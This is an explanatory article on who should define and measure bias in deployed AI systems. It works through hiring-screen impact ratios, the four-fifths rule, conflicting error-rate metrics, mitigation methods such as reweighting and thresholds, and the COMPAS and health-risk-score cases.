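# Who should take part in defining and measuring bias in deployed AI systems

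## What is bias in a deployed AI system, and who makes the choices behind it?

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, price loans, estimate how ill patients are and turn speech into text. Such a system is biased when it systematically treats or serves some groups of people differently from others in a way that someone has reason to call unfair. The difference is often in a decision, as when a screening tool rejects more women than men, but it can also be in the quality of a service. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) cites a study of five US metropolitan areas in which commercial speech-recognition systems had roughly twice the word-error rate for speakers who identified as Black.

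A system is deployed once an organisation uses it on real people. The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it. They are often different companies, so an employer that uses a tool to reject an applicant may know little about how the developer built it.

A computer can count how many women and men a screening system lets through, but people have to decide whether women and men are the right groups to compare, whether that count is the right measure, and how large a gap they will accept.

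### Two meanings of the word

Engineers and statisticians mostly use "bias" to mean systematic error. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts it with random error, which balances out on average. For example, a bathroom scale that always adds two kilos is biased, while one whose readings vary randomly around the true weight is only imprecise.

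In ethics and law, bias means an unfair difference between people. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) uses Danks and London's division of bias into moral bias (a departure from principles such as equity), legal bias (prejudice that breaks a written rule against discrimination) and statistical bias, and warns that correcting one may leave the others in place. For example, if a firm promoted mostly men for twenty years, a model trained on its complete and accurate records may predict future promotions very well. A statistician will find nothing wrong with the model, but the women it ranks low can rightly complain that it is unfair. Statistical bias can also exist without unfairness. An online shop's recommendations lean towards what each customer already likes, and Schwartz and colleagues count some biases of that kind as deliberate and beneficial.

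Much of the argument about AI bias comes from confusing these meanings. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper that describes AI researchers and their critics as talking past one another, identifies a separate confusion between where a bias is and who is responsible for it. An engineer can trace a gap to the training data without settling whether the engineer, the manager who approved the data or the client who supplied it should answer for the gap.

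Some researchers have tried to define bias without requiring a judgement about what is unfair. Ahmad and colleagues call a system biased if at least one widely accepted fairness metric shows any gap above zero for a protected attribute. A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's results across groups or between similar individuals, and a protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Their test can be checked, but it counts nearly every system as biased, because two groups of real people almost never come out exactly equal on every measure. The older survey *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) instead describes bias as an inclination for or against a person or group, especially in a way "considered to be unfair". That is harder to compute, but it leaves room for the judgement people have to make.

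### A hiring screen in numbers

Suppose a company uses an AI system to decide which job applicants get an interview. One hundred women and 100 men apply, and the system selects 30 of the women and 50 of the men.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Here it is 30% for women (30 of 100) and 50% for men (50 of 100). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so for women it is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

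The best-known benchmark for impact ratios is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", which means the employer may have to justify the procedure. The hiring screen's ratio of 0.6 is well below that threshold. With men passing at 50%, the screen would have had to pass 40 women to reach 0.8.

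*Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, describes the four-fifths threshold as a rule of thumb for keeping enforcement staff focused on serious discrepancies, "not intended as a legal definition". According to the EEOC (2024), a smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. For example, if three of ten women and five of ten men are selected, the ratio is 0.6. Chance alone often produces a gap that wide, and selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.8. With a hundred applicants in each group, chance would produce a gap as wide as 30 against 50, which is also a ratio of 0.6, only about four times in a thousand.

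The rule's official standing is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on law, concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the main federal statute on job discrimination. The Justice Department argued that they had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying the law on disparate impact (neutral rules that burden one group more without sufficient justification) to hiring technology, defends that law as a foundational protection in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, while Title VII itself stays in force. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw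 Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review, and no final rule appears to have come out by early December. The calculation will probably remain in use even if the guidelines are rescinded, because other governments have adopted it. New York City, for example, requires employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools.

Selection rates ignore whether the screen was right about anyone. Error rates bring that in, at the price of needing to know the truth. Imagine that someone could find out which applicants would do the job well, and that half of each group would:

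| | Would do the job well | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men passed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Men rejected | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Women passed | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Women rejected | 26 | 44 | 70 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system flags. Here the trait is doing the job well, and flagging an applicant means passing them, so the rate is 10/50 = 20% for men and 6/50 = 12% for women. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system doesn't flag, which is 10/50 = 20% for men and 26/50 = 52% for women. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, which is 80% for both men (40/50) and women (24/30).

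So a company that reported only precision could call this screen even-handed while it turned away more than half of the women who would have done well. Metrics can also conflict in ways that a better model can't fix. Which error does harm depends on how the system is used. In hiring, a false negative denies a capable applicant an interview, whereas in fraud detection a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion. The false negative rate matters most to the women a hiring screen rejects, but it is also the hardest to measure, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

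### The choices, from first idea to repair

Someone first has to decide what the problem is and whether AI is needed to solve it. A company whose recruiters have more applications than they can handle could use software, but it could also hire another recruiter or write a clearer advertisement. Schwartz and colleagues place both decisions in a "pre-design" stage. They stress that it matters which people or teams hold the most power at this stage, because their limited points of view can affect everything that follows.

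The next choice is the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Employers have no direct record of who is a "good employee", so they use proxies, measures that stand in for it, such as managers' ratings, sales figures and length of service. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), which sorts the ways machine learning goes wrong by the stage at which they enter, classifies bad proxies as "measurement bias". In the standard example from health care, Ahmad and colleagues describe a risk score that used spending as a proxy for illness. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system spent less on them than on other patients who were similarly sick. Burrows judges any hiring screen, old or new, by whether it measures what the job requires.

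The choice of data determines whose past the model learns from. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* distinguishes representation bias, which arises in defining and sampling the population, from historical bias, which arises when the world the data describe conflicts with the values the model should serve. Adding records helps when the sample is too small, but it does little to correct historical bias, such as that in the records of a firm that promoted mostly men.

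The choice of which groups to compare can change whether a tool appears biased, even for the same set of applicants. In 1979 the federal agencies saw no duty to calculate ratios for subgroups such as Black women, reasoning that a neutral procedure that was fair by race and by sex was unlikely to be unfair to a combination of the two. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires ratios for these combinations and includes a hypothetical audit of about 2,570 applicants. The lowest ratio in that audit is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race, both above four-fifths, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, which is below it. The tool selected seven of only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. The city lets an auditor leave such a small category out of the ratios if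 the auditor states a reason. Schwartz and colleagues point out that this method suits disability poorly, because a screening test may treat disabled applicants equally well as a group and still exclude one person whose impairment it cannot accommodate.

The metric might be a selection rate, an error rate, or a test of whether the decision about a person would change if only their sex were different. For tools that give scores, New York's rule uses another metric, the share of each group that scores above the median. The rule's example is a score for "culture fit". The required audit compares the groups' scores but does not check whether culture fit has anything to do with the work.

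Next, someone must decide how big a gap is acceptable. The federal rule of thumb sets the threshold at 0.8, the New York rule requires publication but sets no threshold, and the definition that Ahmad and colleagues use allows no gap. The company can use statistics to judge whether its gap is likely to be due to chance, but not to explain why 40 women would be enough and 39 too few.

Launching a system means accepting whatever gaps remain and deciding how people will use its output. The federal guidelines warn that evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not justify using the same test to rank applicants. The system then needs monitoring because applicants change, recruiters find their own uses for a score, and the system's decisions can feed back into the data it later learns from. New York allows a tool to run for a year on one audit, while Ahmad and colleagues want continuous checks.

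The final choice is the remedy, and the arithmetic gives little guidance on it. The company could raise its impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by passing ten more women. Passing thirteen fewer men would raise it to 0.81 (30/37) without giving any more women an interview. The company could also retrain the model, have recruiters reread the rejected applications, compensate the rejected applicants, or drop the screen.

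### The people who might make them

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises Friedman and Nissenbaum's account, in which a client's prejudices can enter a system as easily as a designer's, even when both mean well. Many people could therefore be a source of bias. The descriptions below are of tendencies, and one person may fill more than one role.

| Party | What they know | What they tend to want |
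|---|---|---|
| Engineers | How the data and the model behave, and what they can measure | An accurate system and a clear target |
| Product managers | Customers, costs and deadlines | A product that ships and sells |
| Lawyers | Statutes, past cases and the likelihood of a claim | Little legal exposure |
| Ethics staff | Research on harm, and failures elsewhere | A say before the main choices harden |
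| Domain experts, such as recruiters or doctors | What good work looks like, and what the records leave out | A tool that fits the job |
| Deployers | Their own staff and applicants, and how people really use the output | Quicker or cheaper decisions that they can defend |
| Regulators | The purpose of the rules, and complaints across many firms | Compliance that they can check |
| Auditors | Methods of testing, and results from other systems | Access to data, firm criteria and, if hired, more work |
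| Affected people | What a wrong decision costs, and facts about their lives that no file holds | Fair treatment, reasons and a way to object |

These wants conflict. The National Law Review article advises employers to keep analysing their workforce data, but to do it through lawyers, under privilege, because a candid self-assessment might otherwise be disclosed in court. This is sensible advice for the employer, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to read the assessment. New York's model case shows a typical division of labour, in which the employer asks the vendor for an audit, the vendor gives an independent auditor data pooled from several employers, and the auditor calculates the ratios. Applicants get ten business days' notice of the tool and a summary on a website.

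People disagree about who should decide. NIST observes that people often see AI bias as a technical problem, and those who do can argue that gaps are quantities engineers know how to measure and shrink, and that a committee would mostly add delay. Schwartz and colleagues think this view is too narrow and call for involving many disciplines and stakeholders, because law, institutions and human habits shape the result as much as code does. Advocates of stronger participation reply that this still leaves professionals deciding about other people, and that those who suffer from the errors should have real power over the system, up to a veto. Some critics would reject certain systems outright, arguing that if nobody should sort people by "culture fit", measuring the sorting more carefully only makes it look respectable.

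## How much of the problem can engineers solve?

Bias is hard to detect in human decisions. A recruiter who turns down a woman can always give a reason, and neither she nor a court can easily tell whether it was the real one. The recruiter may not know either. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm takes part in the decision.

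Their argument holds even if nobody understands the code. An auditor with access can examine a model in ways that nobody can examine a recruiter's judgement. The only way to know what the model will do is to run it, but the auditor can run it repeatedly. The auditor can submit an application, change only the applicant's sex, and compare the two scores. The auditor can also find out which records the engineers used and which outcome they trained the model to predict. If women get worse scores, these checks help to show whether the gap comes from the use of sex itself, the chosen outcome, the other inputs, or differences between applicants that existed before they applied.

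Algorithms may also be easier to fix than people. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies that he co-wrote. For the first, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent fictitious résumés to real employers and found that a white-sounding name increased callbacks by 50%. The work took months of faxing, and an average across employers couldn't show which firms had discriminated. The second study examined the health risk score that used spending as a proxy for illness. Finding the bias was a statistical exercise, equivalent to querying the algorithm about a patient hundreds of thousands of times. The researchers and the manufacturer each then built a prototype that would fix the bias. Employers' attitudes have proved much harder to change, and Mullainathan calls the effect of implicit bias training "modest at best".

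The claims in both works depend on safeguards. Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect than it is now. Mullainathan adds a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, which he said in 2019 did not exist. They also agree that bias enters through people's choices of the outcome, the inputs and the training sample.

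The contrast with human decisions is less sharp where people keep good records. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, apply one test to both. They used New York police records from 2008 and 2009 to estimate each stopped pedestrian's risk of carrying a weapon, and compared frisk rates in 2010 and 2011 among people with the same estimated risk. Officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than equally risky white ones. A standard regression that controlled for everything on the officers' forms found a gap of only 3 to 4 points, because it adjusted for reasons such as "furtive movements" that predict weapons poorly. So outsiders can audit human decisions on a large scale if someone has to fill in a form for each decision. They still can't rerun a stop with a pedestrian of another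 race, or change every officer's rule overnight.

### Changing the data, the training or the decision

Suppose the company with the hiring screen trains a new model on its own past decisions, in which it hired 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the same pattern as before. The new model will probably learn to favour men.

Reweighting, a method from Kamiran and Calders, leaves the records as they are but makes some count for more than others. Each record gets the weight

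weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

where the label is the recorded outcome, here hired or not hired. The top of the fraction is the share of records that would fall in a cell if sex and hiring were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that really does. Women make up half of the records and 40% of all records show a hire (80 of 200), so without any link between the two, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They make up 15%, so each gets a weight of 0.20/0.15 = 1.33.

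| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 30 | 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 | 40 |
| Women not hired | 70 | 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 | 60 |
| Men hired | 50 | 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 | 40 |
| Men not hired | 50 | 0.30/0.25 = 1.20 | 60 |

After weighting, men and women each contribute 40 hires. During training, a mistake about a hired woman counts for a third more than before and a mistake about a hired man for a fifth less, so linking sex to success does little to reduce the model's training error. The method takes little computation and works with most kinds of model. Amsterdam, for example, tried it on a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate.

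*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows what the weights do in a logistic regression, a common and simple type of model, when group membership is one of its inputs. The weights shift each group's estimates towards the overall rate. In the hiring example, they multiply the odds of success by about 1.56 for every woman and by 0.67 for every man. If the company hires everyone whose estimated chance is above 50%, an engineer who has only adjusted some old records has in effect kept the old model and set the bar at 39% for women and 60% for men.

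Engineers can also change the goal of training so that the model makes as few mistakes as possible within a set limit, for instance that selection rates may differ between groups by at most five percentage points. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes a classic method by Agarwal and colleagues that turns this task into a series of ordinary training runs. In the hiring case, the engineer trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty for rejecting women or selecting men, and trains again. The final system picks at random among the resulting models, in proportions that keep mistakes as low as the limit allows, so two identical applicants can get different answers.

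A simpler version adds the gap to the quantity that training minimises:

error rate + λ × gap in selection rates

The screen in the earlier example made 52 mistakes on 200 applicants, an error rate of 26%, with a gap of 20 points. Another model might have an error rate of 28% and a gap of 5 points. Training selects the model with the lower total of error rate plus λ times the gap. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.36 for the old model and 0.305 for the new one, so training selects the new one. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.28 and 0.285, so it selects the old one. Someone has to choose λ, and so decide how many extra mistakes to accept for a smaller gap.

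Engineers can also adjust the threshold, the score at which an applicant passes, without changing the model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) describes separate thresholds for each group as a common practice in fair classification. The company could lower the threshold for women until the screen meets the four-fifths rule. If it cared more about missed talent, it could lower the threshold until 40 of the 50 women who would do the job well pass, the same share as for men. This needs no retraining, so a deployer can do it with a model it bought and can't modify. But the deployer has to know each applicant's sex when it decides and openly treat the two sexes differently, which the law may not allow.

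### Looking for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

Models with the same overall accuracy can give conflicting predictions about the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity (*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025). The hiring screen made 32 mistakes about women: it missed 26 who would have done well and passed 6 who would not. A model that missed 16 and wrongly passed 16 would also make 32 mistakes, but it would pass 50 women instead of 30, matching the number of men. No man would lose an interview, although the company would have to hold 20 more.

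*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. The idea matters because, under US disparate impact law, a person who challenges a practice can win by pointing to an alternative that serves the business equally well with less disparity.

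*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers can "almost certainly" find a less discriminatory algorithm with some effort. Laufer and colleagues prove a more limited result. When groups differ in how many members have the predicted trait, some trade-off between accuracy and equal selection is unavoidable, but it only begins at a very high level of accuracy. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do the job well, and that the company measures performance as the share of good applicants it passes minus the share of the others it passes. By their formula, a rule with equal selection rates can reach 0.8 on this measure. The hiring screen in the earlier example passed 64% of the good applicants and 16% of the rest, which gives 0.48, so there would be plenty of room for improvement. However, this result is theoretical and doesn't guarantee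 that any real model can reach 0.8.

Laufer and colleagues therefore also searched for models with a smaller gap. They retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on random samples of the data, picked the version with the smallest gap on a second set of data, and tested it on a third. On Adult, a widely used 1996 dataset of income records, the gap fell for every type of model. It fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about one point for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Performance rose slightly for random forests but fell somewhat for logistic regression. On German Credit, a smaller dataset with hardly any gap to begin with, the search made no significant difference.

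Even this search leaves room for argument, because no formula can determine whether a proposed alternative is a good one. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that selects exactly the right people in the company's old data and then accepts every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no gap between groups among new applicants, but no business could use it. They conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness as well as numbers. The US lender Upstart and its outside monitor had a similar disagreement about whether an alternative lending model was accurate enough.

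### How well the fixes hold up

Researchers have tended to test these methods one at a time, on fixed public datasets such as Adult. Much of that work was encouraging. Ionescu and colleagues list several studies in which reweighting raised the rate of positive predictions for groups that had started with a low rate. Those results show what the methods can do when nothing else changes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested the methods under more demanding conditions.

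Ionescu and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of a medical model that predicted whether patients had a condition. Where a minority group had the condition less often than the majority, reweighting reduced the share of the minority's cases that the model missed by about 11 percentage points. Where the minority had it more often (13.5% against 10%), reweighting still narrowed the gap between the groups, from 10.3 points to 2.1. But about three-quarters of that narrowing came from the model getting worse for the minority. It missed 36.8% of their cases instead of 30.7%, or about 82 more people for every 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a team that checked only accuracy and the gap would have reported a success.

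Data also change after launch. Asiaee and Aryan study what happens when the share of people with the predicted trait changes by different amounts in different groups. A group's selection rate depends on that share:

selection rate = share with the trait × true positive rate + share without it × false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags. Suppose the company has set its thresholds so that the screen passes 80% of good applicants and 20% of the others, among both women and men. If half of each group would do the job well, the selection rate is 50% for both. Then a recruitment campaign brings in many more women, and only 30% of the women who now apply would do well. The selection rate for women drops to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, and the impact ratio drops to 0.76, although the model hasn't changed. The error rates stay equal as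 long as both good applicants and the others resemble their earlier counterparts. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, special cases aside, no useful classifier can keep selection rates equal through such a change. Their proposed repair estimates the new shares of good applicants from incoming applications and resets the thresholds without waiting to learn how anyone performed.

Other changes can also upset error rates. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generated slightly altered versions of well-known datasets and measured the gap in true positive rates. Each version was consistent with a different account of what causes what, such as whether sex influences occupation or occupation shapes how people see the sexes. Threshold adjustment held up in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model type, and a related method that also tries to keep the scores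 calibrated did so in 2. Removing sex from the inputs, which is often recommended, reduced the gap by 0.13 in one version of the Adult dataset and increased it by 0.09 in another. Their program searches for the most damaging changes, so these figures overstate how often a fix would fail in ordinary use. They still suggest that a fix's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on the next.

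Medical models show a similar weakness. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) compares several methods as patients' ages move further from those in the training data. With one method, which trains a model to hide patients' ages from a second model, the measured gap between age groups on the MIMIC medical dataset grew from 21.7% to 32.2%, close to the result with no correction. Some researchers are trying to build the expected change into the method. Taturyan and colleagues train models whose guarantees hold across a range of group mixes, so nobody has to know the mix in advance.

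Fixing one gap can also leave another in place or create a new one. Suppose a company hired 60% of white men and Black women but 40% of Black men and white women, with equal numbers in each of the four groups. Its hiring rate is 50% for each sex and 50% for each race, so an engineer who checks sex and race separately will find nothing to correct. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) describes how a model can learn such a pattern from training data that look unbiased until someone considers the two attributes together. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found that reducing bias by sex could worsen bias by race, or the other way round, though some methods caused less of this harm than others.

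Checking every combination of demographic traits soon produces very small groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard metrics often raise false alarms about small groups while missing real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes adapting the statistical test to the size of the group and reporting the smallest gap that could be detected with the data. For a group as small as the 17 Native American women in New York's model audit, it may be impossible to tell whether there is a gap.

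Combining several fixes sometimes helps. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) built a tool that tries twelve methods alone and in combination and checks the results for intersecting groups. On artificial data in which they had planted particular kinds of bias, combinations reduced gaps between groups more on average than single methods did, with a modest loss of performance. On a real task, predicting strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat, some combinations improved both fairness and performance, while others did nothing or made matters worse. A team therefore has to test, on its own data, the exact combination it plans to use.

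Applicants may also face several systems, each with its own small gap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, warns that such gaps can compound when the systems work independently, and that researchers understand little about how fairness guarantees combine. For example, a résumé filter, an online test and a video assessment might each have an impact ratio of 0.9 for women. Each would pass the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which fails it. An engineer responsible for only one of the three would have no reason to notice the combined gap.

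### What the methods need before they can start

All these methods require choosing a metric to improve, and improving one metric may not improve another. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) looks at recourse, meaning how much a person would have to change to turn a refusal into an approval. Across five benchmark datasets, the study found that making credit predictions fairer did not necessarily make recourse fairer. A lender could approve women and men at equal rates, yet the women it refused might have to change more than the refused men to be approved.

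The methods also need a list of groups and data on who belongs to them. An engineer searching for a less discriminatory model needs to know the sex of the people in the test data, even though the resulting model may never use sex as an input. Group data can also improve the model itself. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a college that relies on teachers' letters of recommendation. If teachers write weaker letters for Black pupils, only a model with access to race can detect that these pupils do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Legal limits on collecting and using such data can therefore rule out some technical fixes.

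Finally, engineers need a target variable that they can trust. Jung and colleagues could check whether a pedestrian had a weapon only if an officer had frisked that person, so they had to estimate the risk for everyone else. Large gaps remained even when they allowed for errors of half the average risk in those estimates. It is harder to allow for a target that is wrong in a different way for each group. Ionescu and colleagues discuss postpartum depression, for which doctors are less likely to screen or treat women from ethnic minorities. A low recorded rate may mean that these women are healthier, or that doctors missed their cases. Reweighting may partly correct the error if doctors missed cases, but if the women really are healthier, it will lead the model to miss more cases in other groups. The weights are the same either way, and engineers can't tell from the records alone which explanation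 is right.

Mullainathan calls the use of spending to measure sickness "a subtle engineering choice", and in one sense it was, since changing it required a new model but no legislation. But recognizing the mistake required knowing how unequally the health system spends its money. His co-authors on that study were a professor of health policy, a clinical fellow and a professor of medicine.

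## Which decisions about bias cannot be made by technical means?

Engineers can reduce a gap between groups once someone has chosen a metric, a target variable and the groups to compare. Only some of these choices are value judgements, although critics often describe all of them that way. Others depend on facts that a study can settle, and a better model can remove some conflicts.

### Metrics that conflict

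If a trait is more common in one group than in another, a system that makes mistakes can't come out equal on every metric. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives this from an identity that holds for any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that has the trait. PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The system correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group and produces (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the share of the group wrongly flagged by the share without the trait, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

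Suppose a system screens two groups of 1,000 people each for a trait with a base rate of 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. Its precision is 80% and its false negative rate is 20% in both groups. In the first group, it correctly flags 400 of the 500 people with the trait and wrongly flags 100 of the 500 without it, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it correctly flags 160 of 200 and wrongly flags 40 of 800, a false positive rate of 5%. People without the trait are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first group, although a flag is equally reliable in both.

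Chouldechova describes three ways to set such a system, each of which gives up one kind of equality. For these two groups they work out as follows, with the first group's figure before the slash:

| What is equal | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate | People wrongly flagged | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negative rate | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 5% | 100 / 40 | 100 / 40 |
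| Precision and false positive rate | 80% / 80% | 80% / 20% | 5% / 5% | 25 / 40 | 400 / 40 |
| Both error rates | 80% / 50% | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 100 / 160 | 100 / 40 |

No calculation can rank these rows. If a flag means jail, moving from the first row to the second spares 75 innocent people in the first group. If a flag means medical help, the same move denies that help to 300 people who need it.

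The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores US defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether the defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high score was equally reliable for both races, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend.

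Both sides' calculations were correct. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Longer criminal records did not explain the whole gap in false positive rates. After adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, Black defendants who did not reoffend still had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk rating compared with white defendants who did not reoffend.

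Northpointe's metric matters most to a judge who has to interpret a score, and ProPublica's matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova calculates how much sentences would differ between groups, among people who don't reoffend, if defendants rated high-risk got the longest permitted sentence and the rest got the shortest. The average difference is the length of the sentencing range multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a range of zero to 12 months and the example's false positive rates of 20% and 5%, non-reoffenders in the first group would serve 1.8 months more on average.

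Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that organisations face such a hard choice less often than the mathematics suggests, because the identity rules out only exact equality, which few of them need. They searched five real datasets for selections of people in which precision and both error rates were nearly equal across groups. They found such selections for 29 of the 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of grouping people. Differences between groups could often be kept within five percentage points when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20. This was easier when base rates were close to 50%, the model was accurate and the system selected few people.

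The gap in false positive rates is harder to close in the example above, where the base rates are 30 points apart. If we let the first group's precision rise to 85% and its false negative rate to 25%, its false positive rate falls to 13%, still 8 points above the second group's. A better model would narrow the gap to 5 points. If precision were 92% in the first group and 90% in the second, and the system still missed 20% of each, the false positive rates would be 7% and 2%. For COMPAS, where the base rates were 12 points apart, Chouldechova found that allowing small differences in precision made a wide range of error rates possible.

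This reply is limited because Bell and colleagues selected people whose outcomes they already knew. They proved that a suitable selection exists, but didn't show how to train a model that finds it. They also didn't include selection rates among the three metrics they tried to reconcile. The system in the example flags 500 people in one group and 200 in the other, an impact ratio of 0.4. If a flag meant a job interview, the system would fail the four-fifths rule badly. Measuring benefits instead of errors can lead to similar conflicts. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that different ways of requiring help to be equally effective for every group can contradict each other.

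The well-known conflict between metrics is therefore a weaker argument against leaving fairness to engineers than it seems. Even when all the metrics are compatible, someone has to choose which ones matter and how closely a system must meet them. Bell and colleagues want organisations to set that tolerance in advance, in consultation with stakeholders and experts in the field.

### What the system predicts

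COMPAS has another problem that no choice of metric can fix. It is meant to predict crime, but the records it relies on show arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, the base rates of 51% and 39% are wrong by different amounts, and so is every metric calculated from them.

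The best-documented case of a bad target is a health risk score that used spending as a proxy for illness. US health systems used the score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) with data that outside researchers rarely get: the score's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

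The model predicted cost accurately and did not use race as an input. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and white patients $34,059. But the score understated how ill Black patients were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

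To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a different selection. They compared the white patients just above the 97th percentile with the Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used illnesses that the researchers already knew about, whereas a working model has to predict them. They also trained three new models that differed only in the target, and looked at the top 3% of patients that each one picked:

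| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A realistic change of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a smaller effect than the 46.5% might suggest. Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

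The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build a better target into a future version of the product.

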